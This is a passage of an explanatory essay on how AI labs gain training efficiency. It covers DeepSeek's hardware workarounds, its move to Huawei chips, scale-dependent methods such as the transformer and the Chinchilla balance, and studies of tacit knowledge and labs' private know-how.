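Nvidia made the H800 to comply with American export rules. It resembles the H100, but Nvidia cut the speed of the links between chips in the same machine from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek's H800s could therefore do arithmetic quickly but were slow to exchange data. DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over 2,000, citing policy and regulatory constraints.

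DeepSeek first placed different layers and experts on different chips. This let it avoid tensor parallelism, the most demanding way of dividing a model, which splits each matrix between chips that must then constantly exchange partial results. Communication was still a problem for the experts, because every token has to reach the eight that the router picks for it.

V3 spreads each layer's 256 experts across eight machines, each with eight chips and 32 experts. Data moves about four times as fast inside a machine as between machines. If a token's eight experts were on eight different machines, the software would send the token over the slow network eight times. DeepSeek therefore limits each token to four machines. The router ranks the machines by the sum of their two highest expert scores, keeps the top four, and picks eight experts from those. The software sends one copy of the token to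 each chosen machine, and the faster internal links carry it to the right chips. This rule changes the model itself, because the router can't always pick the eight experts with the highest scores.

Even with this limit, communication between experts took about as long as calculation. DeepSeek addressed this with DualPipe, a schedule that feeds small batches of text into both ends of the chain of layers. Each chip can then calculate for one batch while it exchanges data for another. The drawbacks are that DualPipe keeps two copies of the model's weights across the cluster and reserves 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each H800 for moving data. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says the engineers also wrote some of this code with custom low-level Nvidia instructions, so that moving data would interfere less with the calculations.

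### Training with 8-bit numbers

DeepSeek also trained V3 mostly with 8-bit numbers, which no developer of a large open model had done before. Each number has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits. Between 1 and 2, this format can represent only eight values, from 1 to 1.875 in steps of 0.125.

The usual way to fit a matrix into such a format is to multiply all its numbers by one scale, chosen so that the largest just fits. If one number is far larger than the rest, this scaling pushes many of the others towards zero. DeepSeek used a separate scale for each group of 128 numbers in a layer's input and for each 128-by-128 block of weights, so that an outlier affects only the numbers that share its scale.

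The H800 also adds up 8-bit products imprecisely. Its tensor cores keep only about 14 bits of the running total, so they store a total of 10,000 as a whole number, and adding 0.4 doesn't change it. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2%. To reduce the error, DeepSeek moves the partial total to the chip's general-purpose units after every 128 products and adds it to a 32-bit total there.

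Some parts of the model, including attention and the router, stayed in more precise formats. DeepSeek tested the scheme on models with about 16 billion and 230 billion weights, training each on roughly a trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training, a difference DeepSeek considers normal random variation. The 8-bit multiplications could in theory run twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

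### What other labs could reuse

DeepSeek described all these methods and released much of the code, including DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication and DeepEP for communication between experts. The general idea behind each method is useful on many chips, but some details suit only the H800 and closely related chips.

| Method | Useful on many chips | Specific to the H800 or similar chips |
|---|---|---|
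| Limited routing | Send each token to only a few machines | The limit of four machines, chosen for the H800's links |
| Overlap | Calculate for one batch while sending another | Reserving 20 processor blocks; Nvidia's low-level instructions |
| 8-bit training | Give each small group of numbers its own scale | Moving totals to other units after every 128 products |

An H100 owner could reuse nearly all of the 8-bit code, because the H100 and H800 belong to the same generation. But the H100's links are over twice as fast, so its owner had less reason to avoid tensor parallelism. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, applies scales to small groups of values in hardware, which makes part of DeepSeek's workaround unnecessary. Chip-specific code can therefore become obsolete quickly even if nobody finds a better method.

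DeepSeek later published a rule that applies to any chip. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, sending one token to one expert takes 3h bytes of communication and 6hd FLOP of calculation, where h is the length of the token's vector and d is the width of the expert. Dividing the second number by the first gives 2d, which is 6,144 FLOP per byte for the larger V4 model. The chip can hide all the communication behind calculation if:

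chip speed / link speed ≤ 2d

A chip that performs 1,000 trillion FLOP per second would need a link of about 163 gigabytes per second, and a faster link would bring little benefit. A newer overlap scheme based on this idea divides the experts into small groups, called waves, and starts calculating as soon as one wave has its data. DeepSeek tested the scheme on both Nvidia and Huawei chips and found that models ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast in general use. DeepSeek at first released only the Nvidia code, so a lab with other chips could use the idea at once but had to write its own kernel.

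### Moving from Nvidia to Huawei

DeepSeek's attempt to change chips is a useful test of this barrier, because the company already had its recipe, code and engineers. After it released R1 in January 2025, Chinese officials reportedly encouraged it to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* summarises a Financial Times report from that August that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers on site. According to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), it went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the finished model.

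This account depends on three unnamed sources, and DeepSeek has not published details of the failure. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports outside experts' complaints about unstable chips, slow connections between chips and weak software. Any of these would hurt training a model more than running one, because training needs many chips to work together for weeks. Secrecy can't explain the problem, since DeepSeek was trying to move its own methods to different chips.

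DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 with support for Huawei's chips, and Huawei said that its chips had done part of the training, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. In that article, neither company says how much. In June, James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported the Shenzhen government's announcement that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had post-trained the larger V4 model. But Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, noted that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training, though they had succeeded at running models.

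*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes one such move. The institute's engineers post-trained the larger V4 model on Ascend 910C chips. They started from an open-source recipe that reached 11.67% utilisation and raised this to 34.22%, so the same chips did almost three times as much useful work.

The engineers decided against a variant of DualPipe, a good method that would have suited their hardware poorly. Each Ascend chip has 64 gigabytes of memory, and their run already used up to 55. DualPipe would have needed room for two portions of the model on each chip. It would also have brought little benefit, because it mainly hides the delay from traffic between experts, which took only 14.5% of communication time on this cluster with its fast links. Most of the rest went on combining partial results and passing data between groups of layers. The engineers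 instead chose a schedule that reduced the waiting between those groups. They also moved some of the optimiser's data to ordinary computer memory and fetched it back in pieces during other calculations.

Once someone has done this work, others can copy it. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of DeepGEMM, DeepEP and several other libraries. It also added Ascend support to TileLang, a language for writing kernels without controlling every detail of the chip by hand. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe the companies' relationship as an exchange in which Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek can buy, and DeepSeek supplies demanding models and the engineering to make the chips useful. They expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027.

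DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan to industry sources quoted by a Chinese newspaper. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, says that Ascend 950 chips would be the main training hardware. If this works, it will come about two years after DeepSeek's first reported attempt. DeepSeek spent part of that time waiting for better chips, so adapting the software alone would probably have taken less than two years.

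### Google's own chips

Google has designed AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), for more than a decade, and it trains its Gemini models on them. Its model developers can ask colleagues for hardware changes while a chip is still being designed. DeepSeek lacks this option, and its papers include long lists of requests to chipmakers, such as more precise addition of 8-bit products and separate circuits for communication.

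The advantage from codesign takes years to build and is hard to copy. A rival with a complete description of a Gemini model would still have to adapt the model's training software to other chips. To copy the TPU as well, it would need a chip-design team and a manufacturer.

Companies can use TPUs without being able to design them, because Google rents them out, including to Anthropic. Ideas developed for the chips can also spread without the chips themselves. Google developed the bfloat16 number format for its TPUs. It uses 16 bits and gives up some precision to cover a wider range of values. Nvidia later added the format to its own chips, and DeepSeek used it in V3 for calculations that needed more than 8 bits.

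### Can AI write and port the code?

AI systems can already do part of this work. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had sped up an important kernel used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The total saving was much smaller because one kernel is only a small part of a training run.

The Shenzhen engineers built an agent called AuraKernel for Ascend chips. One of its main targets was the part of V4's sparse attention that calculates gradients. This kernel took 17% of all calculation time, although its arithmetic units were busy for less than a tenth of that. The agent works in three stages:

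1. A mathematical solver chooses how to cut the data into tiles that fit the chip's small, fast memory.
2. The agent rewrites the code, checks that the answers are still correct, measures the speed and tries again. It keeps changes that help and can go back to an earlier version when they don't.
3. The agent saves each successful change as a reusable technique for later kernels.

This is good evidence that AI can help with tuning, but weaker evidence that it can port a whole training system. AuraKernel starts from a kernel that already works on Ascend, so someone has to write a correct version first. The threefold rise in utilisation also came partly from changes to scheduling and memory, so it does not measure the agent's contribution. *SLAI T-Rex* adds that AI models were trained on far more code for Nvidia's chips than for others. Agents may therefore be least helpful to labs using other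 chips, which need the help most.

Checking a new kernel may be easier than writing one, because a program can compare its outputs with the old kernel's and time both. These tests produce the clear scores that reinforcement learning needs. AI will therefore probably keep reducing the labour of porting, but better code cannot add memory or faster links to a chip.

### How much is system optimisation worth?

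Researchers disagree about how much this engineering has contributed to AI progress. In the first version of an essay from February 2026, Steven Byrnes credited it with a factor of up to 20. A commenter replied that the right figure was about 2, because the utilisation of large training runs had changed so little:

| Model or system | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 Nvidia V100 | 30% |
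| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 6,000 TPUs | 46% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 2024 | 16,000 Nvidia H100s | 38–43% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 2025 | 32,000 Nvidia H100s | 39% |

The highest figure is less than twice the lowest. The figure for Google's PaLM is within the range of the others, so designing its own chip gave Google no obvious advantage in utilisation, though this measure does not account for what each chip costs.

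Byrnes accepted these figures and revised the argument in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Byrnes now guesses that optimisation could bring a 20-fold gain only over a crude first version on the same hardware, and that the gains remaining after many months of work on that hardware might still add up to a factor of 3. Byrnes also argues that such gains can't continue indefinitely, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and a number can't have less than one bit.

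The two sides are largely measuring different things. In one of Byrnes's examples, a lab with 60% utilisation buys more chips, and the extra communication reduces utilisation to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. Utilisation is no higher than before, but without their work the lab would have lost a third of its useful computing. The commenter agrees that most of this effort goes into keeping up with larger clusters. A factor of 2 is therefore a fair estimate of the historical trend, but it understates what a newcomer would lose without the engineering.

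The Shenzhen project is a measured example of that loss. Its engineers gained a factor of 2.9 over an open-source recipe, close to Byrnes's guess of 3 for a system past its crudest stage. This is only one case, and a lab with no recipe would have started further behind.

Utilisation also leaves out some gains. When a lab moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training, much of the improvement looks like it comes from a faster chip, but the lab can use that speed only with methods like DeepSeek's. This is another reason the commenter's factor of 2 is probably too low.

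Still, labs that already do this well have limited room to improve. A lab at 40% utilisation could gain at most another factor of 2.5 on the same chips with the same number format, which is less than the threefold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for a single year of algorithmic progress.

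## Methods whose benefit depends on the size of the training run

A scale-dependent method has a large benefit only in very large training runs, so it can do little for most labs even if it is public and runs well on any chip. The transformer is probably the most important example. According to one group at MIT, the transformer and a rule for dividing compute between model size and data explain most of the measured gains in training efficiency since 2012.

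### Scaling laws

A language model's loss falls in a regular way as its developer spends more compute on training. A simple formula, called a scaling law, describes this well over a wide range:

L = E + A/Cᵅ

C is the training compute and E is the loss that no amount of compute removes. Researchers find A and α by fitting the formula to real training runs. The exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls towards E as compute grows. Ten times the compute removes 19% of the loss above E if α is 0.093, but only 14% if α is 0.067.

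A new method can shift this curve or steepen it. A shift lowers A and leaves α alone. Lowering A by 10% when α is 0.093 is worth about three times as much compute, and this holds for small and large runs alike. A method that steepens the curve raises α. The old method (1) and the new one (2) reach the same loss when A₁/C₁^α₁ = A₂/C₂^α₂, and rearranging this gives the new method's compute-equivalent gain:

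gain = C₁/C₂ = k · C₂^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

Here k is a constant. If the two exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with scale as long as the scaling laws hold.

### Removing one improvement at a time

Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and retuned the learning rate. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

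| Modern component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the input to each step of a layer | Rescaling the result afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | The original transformer's wave-based encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU function in the feed-forward step | GeLU function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
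| Recent learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

These gains do not multiply. When the researchers reversed four of the changes at once to imitate a 2017 transformer, the separate gains implied a combined gain of 3.55, but the measured gain was only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T. Testing the changes separately therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

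They did not test mixture-of-experts layers, but estimated from earlier papers that the layers' gain is at most a factor of 2. They also found that the 2017-style transformer's curve was almost as steep as the modern one's, with an exponent of 0.089 against 0.093. Most of the transformer's later refinements therefore seem to shift the curve slightly.

### From LSTMs to transformers

The large gain came from the transformer itself. Before 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and fitted a scaling law to each, with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer.

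The transformer reached a loss of 5.3 with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much. To reach a loss of 4.4, the transformer took about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and the LSTM needed 29 times as much. These two points are enough for a rough projection:

1. The transformer's compute rose 30-fold and its gain rose by a factor of 29/7.9, or 3.7.
2. The gain therefore grows as compute to the power log 3.7 / log 30, or about 0.38. The two exponents give nearly the same answer, since 0.093/0.067 − 1 = 0.39.
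3. A run of 10²³ FLOP is 10⁸ times larger than the first point, and 10⁸ to the power 0.38 is about 1,100. The gain there would be roughly 7.9 × 1,100, or 9,000.

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the size the researchers use for 2023, the same steps give about 4,000. Their own total for all the changes they considered is 3,360. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is about 6.5 times that total, and better data or many small improvements might explain the difference.

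### The Chinchilla balance

The other scale-dependent change is a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of data should grow in about equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it.

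The two rules can be compared with Hoffmann's formula for loss, which has the same form as Ho and colleagues' equation:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For a run of 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 220 billion weights trained on 75 billion tokens, and a loss of 2.12. The best split according to the formula is about 15 billion weights and 1.1 trillion tokens, with a loss of 2.00. With the best split, a developer could match the Kaplan model's loss using about a seventh of the compute. (The familiar rule of 20 tokens per weight suggests 29 billion weights, which gives almost the same loss as the best split.)

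At 10¹⁹ FLOP, however, the two rules do equally well, so a lab doing training runs of that size would have gained nothing from the correction, even though it is easy to understand.

In the first version of the MIT paper, the transformer and the Chinchilla balance made up 91% of the total gain projected for the largest runs of 2025. That percentage is calculated from the logarithms of the gains, because the gains multiply.

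### How far the projection reaches

The evidence for these large numbers comes from very small models. The transformers in the scaling experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, and the final experiments took three days on eight old V100 chips. At 40 tokens per weight, the largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. A projection to 10²³ FLOP extrapolates to 500,000 times as much compute.

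Small errors in the slope cause large errors in the total when the curves are extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Their total of 3,360 then ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without that fixed point, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. The first version had gains of 6.3 and 26, compared with 7.9 and 29 in the current one. Those earlier figures imply a gain of about 14,000 at 10²³ FLOP, and the first version's total for 2023 was 6,930, about twice the current one.

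The LSTM may also have been poorly tuned. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs. When the MIT group switched off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, the loss of one small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. On the group's own LSTM curve, the same improvement would otherwise take about eight times as much compute, which is as large as the transformer's whole advantage at the smallest scale.

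The original transformer paper allows a rough check of the projection from the LSTM experiments. Sanderson and colleagues calculate from the paper that the transformer matched or beat rival translation systems with 20 to 50 times less compute, in runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The projection gives a factor of about 170 to 370 for runs of that size. The comparison isn't exact, because the rivals were not plain LSTMs and some already used attention, but it suggests that the projection overstates the transformer's advantage over the best alternatives of the time.

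Earlier research on slopes is mixed too. A 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, but a 2022 study of translation found little difference in slope between several designs, including a transformer-LSTM hybrid. So the transformer's advantage very probably grew with scale, but nobody knows whether it is a factor of hundreds or tens of thousands in the largest runs.

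### Progress without new ideas

Scale-dependent methods can also make invention look faster than it is. The compute used in leading training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year. If a lab used the same modern transformer every year and increased its compute at that rate, its methods would seem to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not when measured against an ordinary transformer.

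Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes the same point using the MIT paper's original numbers. The projected gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400-fold if compute grows as it actually did, but only 155-fold if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for nearly all of the 155-fold gain.

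### The Chicago experiments

Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested the same idea with larger models. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little in small runs and much more in large ones. They trained two sizes of a GPT-2-style model for 50,000 steps each and measured how soon each variant reached the final loss of a plain baseline.

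| Method | Their classification | Gain, about 50 million weights | Gain, about 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

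The last two methods made the smaller model worse and roughly matched the baseline in the larger one. The team takes this as support for its classification. But the gains from the methods that supposedly don't depend on size also changed with it, and their combined gain was smaller by almost half in the larger model. If that trend continued, those methods would help little in a large model.

Two model sizes that differ by a factor of about two can't establish a trend, and some of the numbers are inconsistent. In the larger model, multi-query attention reached a loss of 3.535 and sparse attention 3.418, both lower than the baseline's 3.542. By the team's own rule, each should have a gain of at least 1. Multi-query attention is also an odd test case, because it is meant to save memory when a finished model is running, which the experiment did not measure.

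The team bases its larger claims on published results, from which it estimates a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts layers. Josephson, describing the work, attributes perhaps 99% of the total gain to compute-dependent advances.

Both groups therefore credit scale-dependent methods with most of the progress, but they disagree on several details:

- **LSTMs in small runs.** The Chicago team writes that LSTMs are more efficient than transformers at small scales. The MIT group measured a transformer advantage of 7.9 in models with only a few million weights.
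- **Mixture-of-experts layers.** The MIT group treats their gain as a constant of at most 2. Forethought cites two later papers that estimate gains of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 7 at 10²² FLOP, and both found that the gain grows with compute. The Chicago team is probably right that these layers are scale-dependent, though the two estimates are far apart.
- **Combining improvements.** In Chicago's smaller model, the three separate gains multiply to 3.65 and the measured total was 3.48. The MIT group found a much larger shortfall. The groups tested different changes, so both results could be correct.

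A newer experiment supports the MIT group on how improvements combine. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP that paired model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain and newer text gave a 12-fold gain. Multiplying these gives a 44-fold gain, but the yearly rate measured for both together implies only about 15-fold over the six years.

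### Public methods that mainly help large labs

Suppose two labs adopt a new, fully public method whose gain grows with compute as steeply as the transformer's appears to. If one lab has 10,000 times as much compute as the other, its gain from the method would be about 33 times larger, and its lead in effective compute would grow from 10,000 times to about 330,000 times.

Other methods help large labs by solving problems that small labs never encounter. Training becomes unstable and memory runs out as models grow, and according to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, work on model design may have helped mainly by making large amounts of compute usable at all. Moonshot's fix for exploding attention scores is an example, since the problem appeared only in the company's larger tests.

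Small trials can also hide a method's value. A method with a gain of 0.5 at 10¹⁸ FLOP doubles the compute needed for training, so a lab that tested it only at that size would abandon it. But if its gain grew with the exponent of 0.38, it would be about 95 at 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek encountered something like this when it first tried its reasoning training on smaller models and saw no meaningful improvement. Forethought thinks this kind of reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent, but nobody has measured its gain across a range of scales.

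A careful lab can partly get around this by testing a method at several sizes. In the imagined case, tests at 10¹⁶, 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP would give gains of about 0.09, 0.21 and 0.5, an obvious upward trend. One commenter on Josephson's essay argues that the real issue is predictability, because a method that works badly in small runs can still be easy to discover there if its improvement is predictable. Another commenter points out that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from runs 1,000 times smaller.

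In reply to a similar objection from Tom Davidson, Josephson argues that a leading lab's "small" experiments may use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most independent researchers have. The history of scaling laws supports this reply. Kaplan and colleagues ran a careful series of small experiments but got the balance between model size and data wrong. Later researchers blamed the small size of the models, the way the team counted weights, and a warm-up period that was the same length in every run. Correcting the rule took two years and larger experiments. Predicting from small runs works, but it is less reliable for a lab that lacks the compute to check the prediction at an intermediate size.

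### Could a small lab find an approach that needs little compute?

Some researchers expect ideas to start mattering more than scale. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and 2026 onward as another age of research. If Sutskever is right, a small lab might find a new approach and overtake the leaders without a large computing cluster.

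A small lab could find such a method. The transformer first worked in runs that would take about an hour on one modern chip. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki writes that deep learning has a long history of simple insights that everyone missed for years.

The speed contest that produced Muon shows how much people with few chips can achieve. According to The Decoder's article on how METR compares the costs of human and AI research, contestants made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, an average of about 4% per step. METR estimates that each 1% gain in speed cost roughly $2,500 in labour, a figure it calls very uncertain. At that rate, the whole improvement would have cost about $900,000. But many of the contestants' tricks were tuned to one tiny model and may not work on large ones.

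Using the discovery to overtake the leaders is much harder. A lab with 10,000 times less compute than its largest rival needs a 10,000-fold efficiency gain that the rival lacks just to catch up. None of the later refinements that the MIT group tested gave even a twofold gain. A method that steepens the curve could provide a large enough gain, but only in large runs, which the small lab cannot afford. If the method then leaks, the rival benefits more than the lab that invented it.

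A small lab would gain more from a method whose benefit shrinks as training runs grow. Careful selection of training text may be one, since a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text. According to a paper cited by Forethought, filtering helps at low compute, but with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Such a method would improve small models without threatening the leading labs.

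DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of a lab getting strong performance from less compute. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. Yet DeepSeek needed a cluster of about 2,000 chips, and Josephson notes that its most valuable methods work best at scale.

Events in 2026 have not supported the idea that scale matters less. OpenAI's sudden improvement in pretraining came partly from long-term investment in compute, and the abilities that followed appeared only in its strongest models. According to Pachocki, the models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once their log-perplexity fell to about 0.76, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4. A lab that trains only small models would not see these abilities in its experiments.

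A completely different way of learning might not follow these patterns, because a scaling law fitted to transformers can't predict how another method will perform. AI may also make such a discovery cheaper. In METR's test the best agents, running on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved the contest record by only 1% to 1.5%, but stronger models have replaced both. Pachocki reports that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's latest models and thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Small labs that can rent such models could make some of those discoveries, but they would still need a large cluster to benefit fully from any that are scale-dependent.

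## Know-how held by people, and what a lab's private methods are worth

A lab can have a method's paper, its code and enough chips, and still lack the tacit knowledge of the people who made the method work. Those people could write down skills they haven't recorded yet, but any skill they can't put into words has to spread through people who have it.

The best studies of tacit knowledge are by sociologists of science and cover lasers and atomic bombs. Research on AI labs mostly measures the value of everything a lab keeps private, which includes more than tacit knowledge.

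### A laser that nobody built from a paper

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how seven British laboratories learned to build the laser.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or phoned a laboratory that had one, or had taken on someone from there. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

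In a Physics Today *Q&A*, Collins described a common reason the laser failed. A builder with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode too long, and the wire's inductance, or resistance to sudden changes in current, stopped the laser from working. Builders who had visited another laboratory made a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

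Experts also passed on requirements that turned out to be unnecessary. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. A third filed them roughly by hand, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both methods worked. Collins estimated that better contact between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

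Some of the missing knowledge was kept secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that the lab's articles always contained enough to prove the result but never enough for others to repeat it. Personal contact was not always essential. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version of the laser, and Collins accepted that someone could reinvent the laser without reading anything about it.

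### Copying the atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) similarly argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, much of their skill would be lost when they died, and a later generation would partly have to reinvent the weapons.

Their main evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the American design. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, recounts that in June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed diagram and description of the bomb that the United States would soon drop on Nagasaki. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had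 worked on the American project.

These delays reflect more than missing skill, because the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war. Better evidence comes from Livermore, the second weapons laboratory, which the United States opened in 1952. Dennis reports in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Livermore's designers had all the written knowledge of the first laboratory, Los Alamos, but their first two tests still failed. One explosion didn't knock down the tower that held the device. The team was deliberately trying new designs and materials, which may also have contributed to the failures. Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that the lack of it is unlikely to stop the programme.

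### What changes when the method is software

Having the code avoids much of the problem the laser builders faced. A lab that copies a training program gets every setting in it, including those whose importance nobody has noticed. If the lab also has the same chips and data, it can closely reproduce the original run without understanding why the settings work.

The problem returns when the copier changes the method or the hardware. Zhipu AI ran into it when combining DeepSeek's compressed attention with Muon, and DeepSeek itself did when it tried to move its training to Huawei's chips. A copier then needs to know why the original developers chose a setting, and the code may not record that.

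A lab that has the code also needs people who can judge which experiment to run next. American weapons designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, yet they insisted to MacKenzie and Spinardi that these did not replace human judgement. Dennis writes that it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. AI labs may depend in the same way on a few people who decide which methods go into a large training run.

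AI researchers can probably rebuild lost skill faster than weapons designers can, because they can test an idea on a small model in minutes or hours. This advantage is weakest for problems that appear only in the largest runs, such as the exploding attention scores that Moonshot encountered when it scaled up Muon.

### Files and skill that leave with an employee

Employees who leave a lab may take documents, skill or both. In February 2025 the US Justice Department announced an expanded indictment of a Chinese national who had worked for a major American technology company. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the employee allegedly uploaded proprietary technical information and then left to start an "early-stage technology company".

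Such cases concern files, which investigators can find and a court can order someone to return. It is much harder to prove that a former employee is using a remembered insight. The employee may not know the insight is secret, as the RAND researchers point out. California, home to most of the leading American labs, also refuses to enforce most agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor. Employees can therefore legally take their skills to another lab, even when they cannot take the related documents.

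Hiring skilled people has been a way to acquire know-how in other fields. In the 1930s, many physicists could not build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, from the papers published by Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley. According to Dennis, when Merle Tuve wanted one in Washington, he ensured success by bringing in a Berkeley graduate.

Meta tried this on a much larger scale in 2025, when it recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new superintelligence lab. But it also bought a large stake in the data company Scale AI and spent heavily on chips, so even a sharp improvement in its later models would not show how much the recruits' skill was worth. Start-ups founded by researchers from leading labs have the opposite problem, because they usually have far fewer chips than the labs their founders left.

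### Measuring the "secret sauce"

If private know-how matters, some developers should get better results than others from the same amount of compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and fitted this equation:

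ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

Here y is the score, corrected for guessing, and C is the training compute. The left side is the score's log-odds, which have no upper limit. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. The period term covers improvements that all developers share, the developer term covers a company's lasting advantage, and the model term covers whatever remains.

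Dividing a term by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a compute multiplier. Microsoft's developer term is 1.41, which gives a factor of about 60, so Microsoft typically reached a given score with about a sixtieth of the compute that small developers needed.

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, the developer explained 14%, and differences between individual models explained 47%. After allowing for the developer and the release period, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. A company's methods therefore don't seem to produce equally good results each time. Some of this spread probably comes from models built for special purposes, such as mathematics, whose strengths a general test does not measure.

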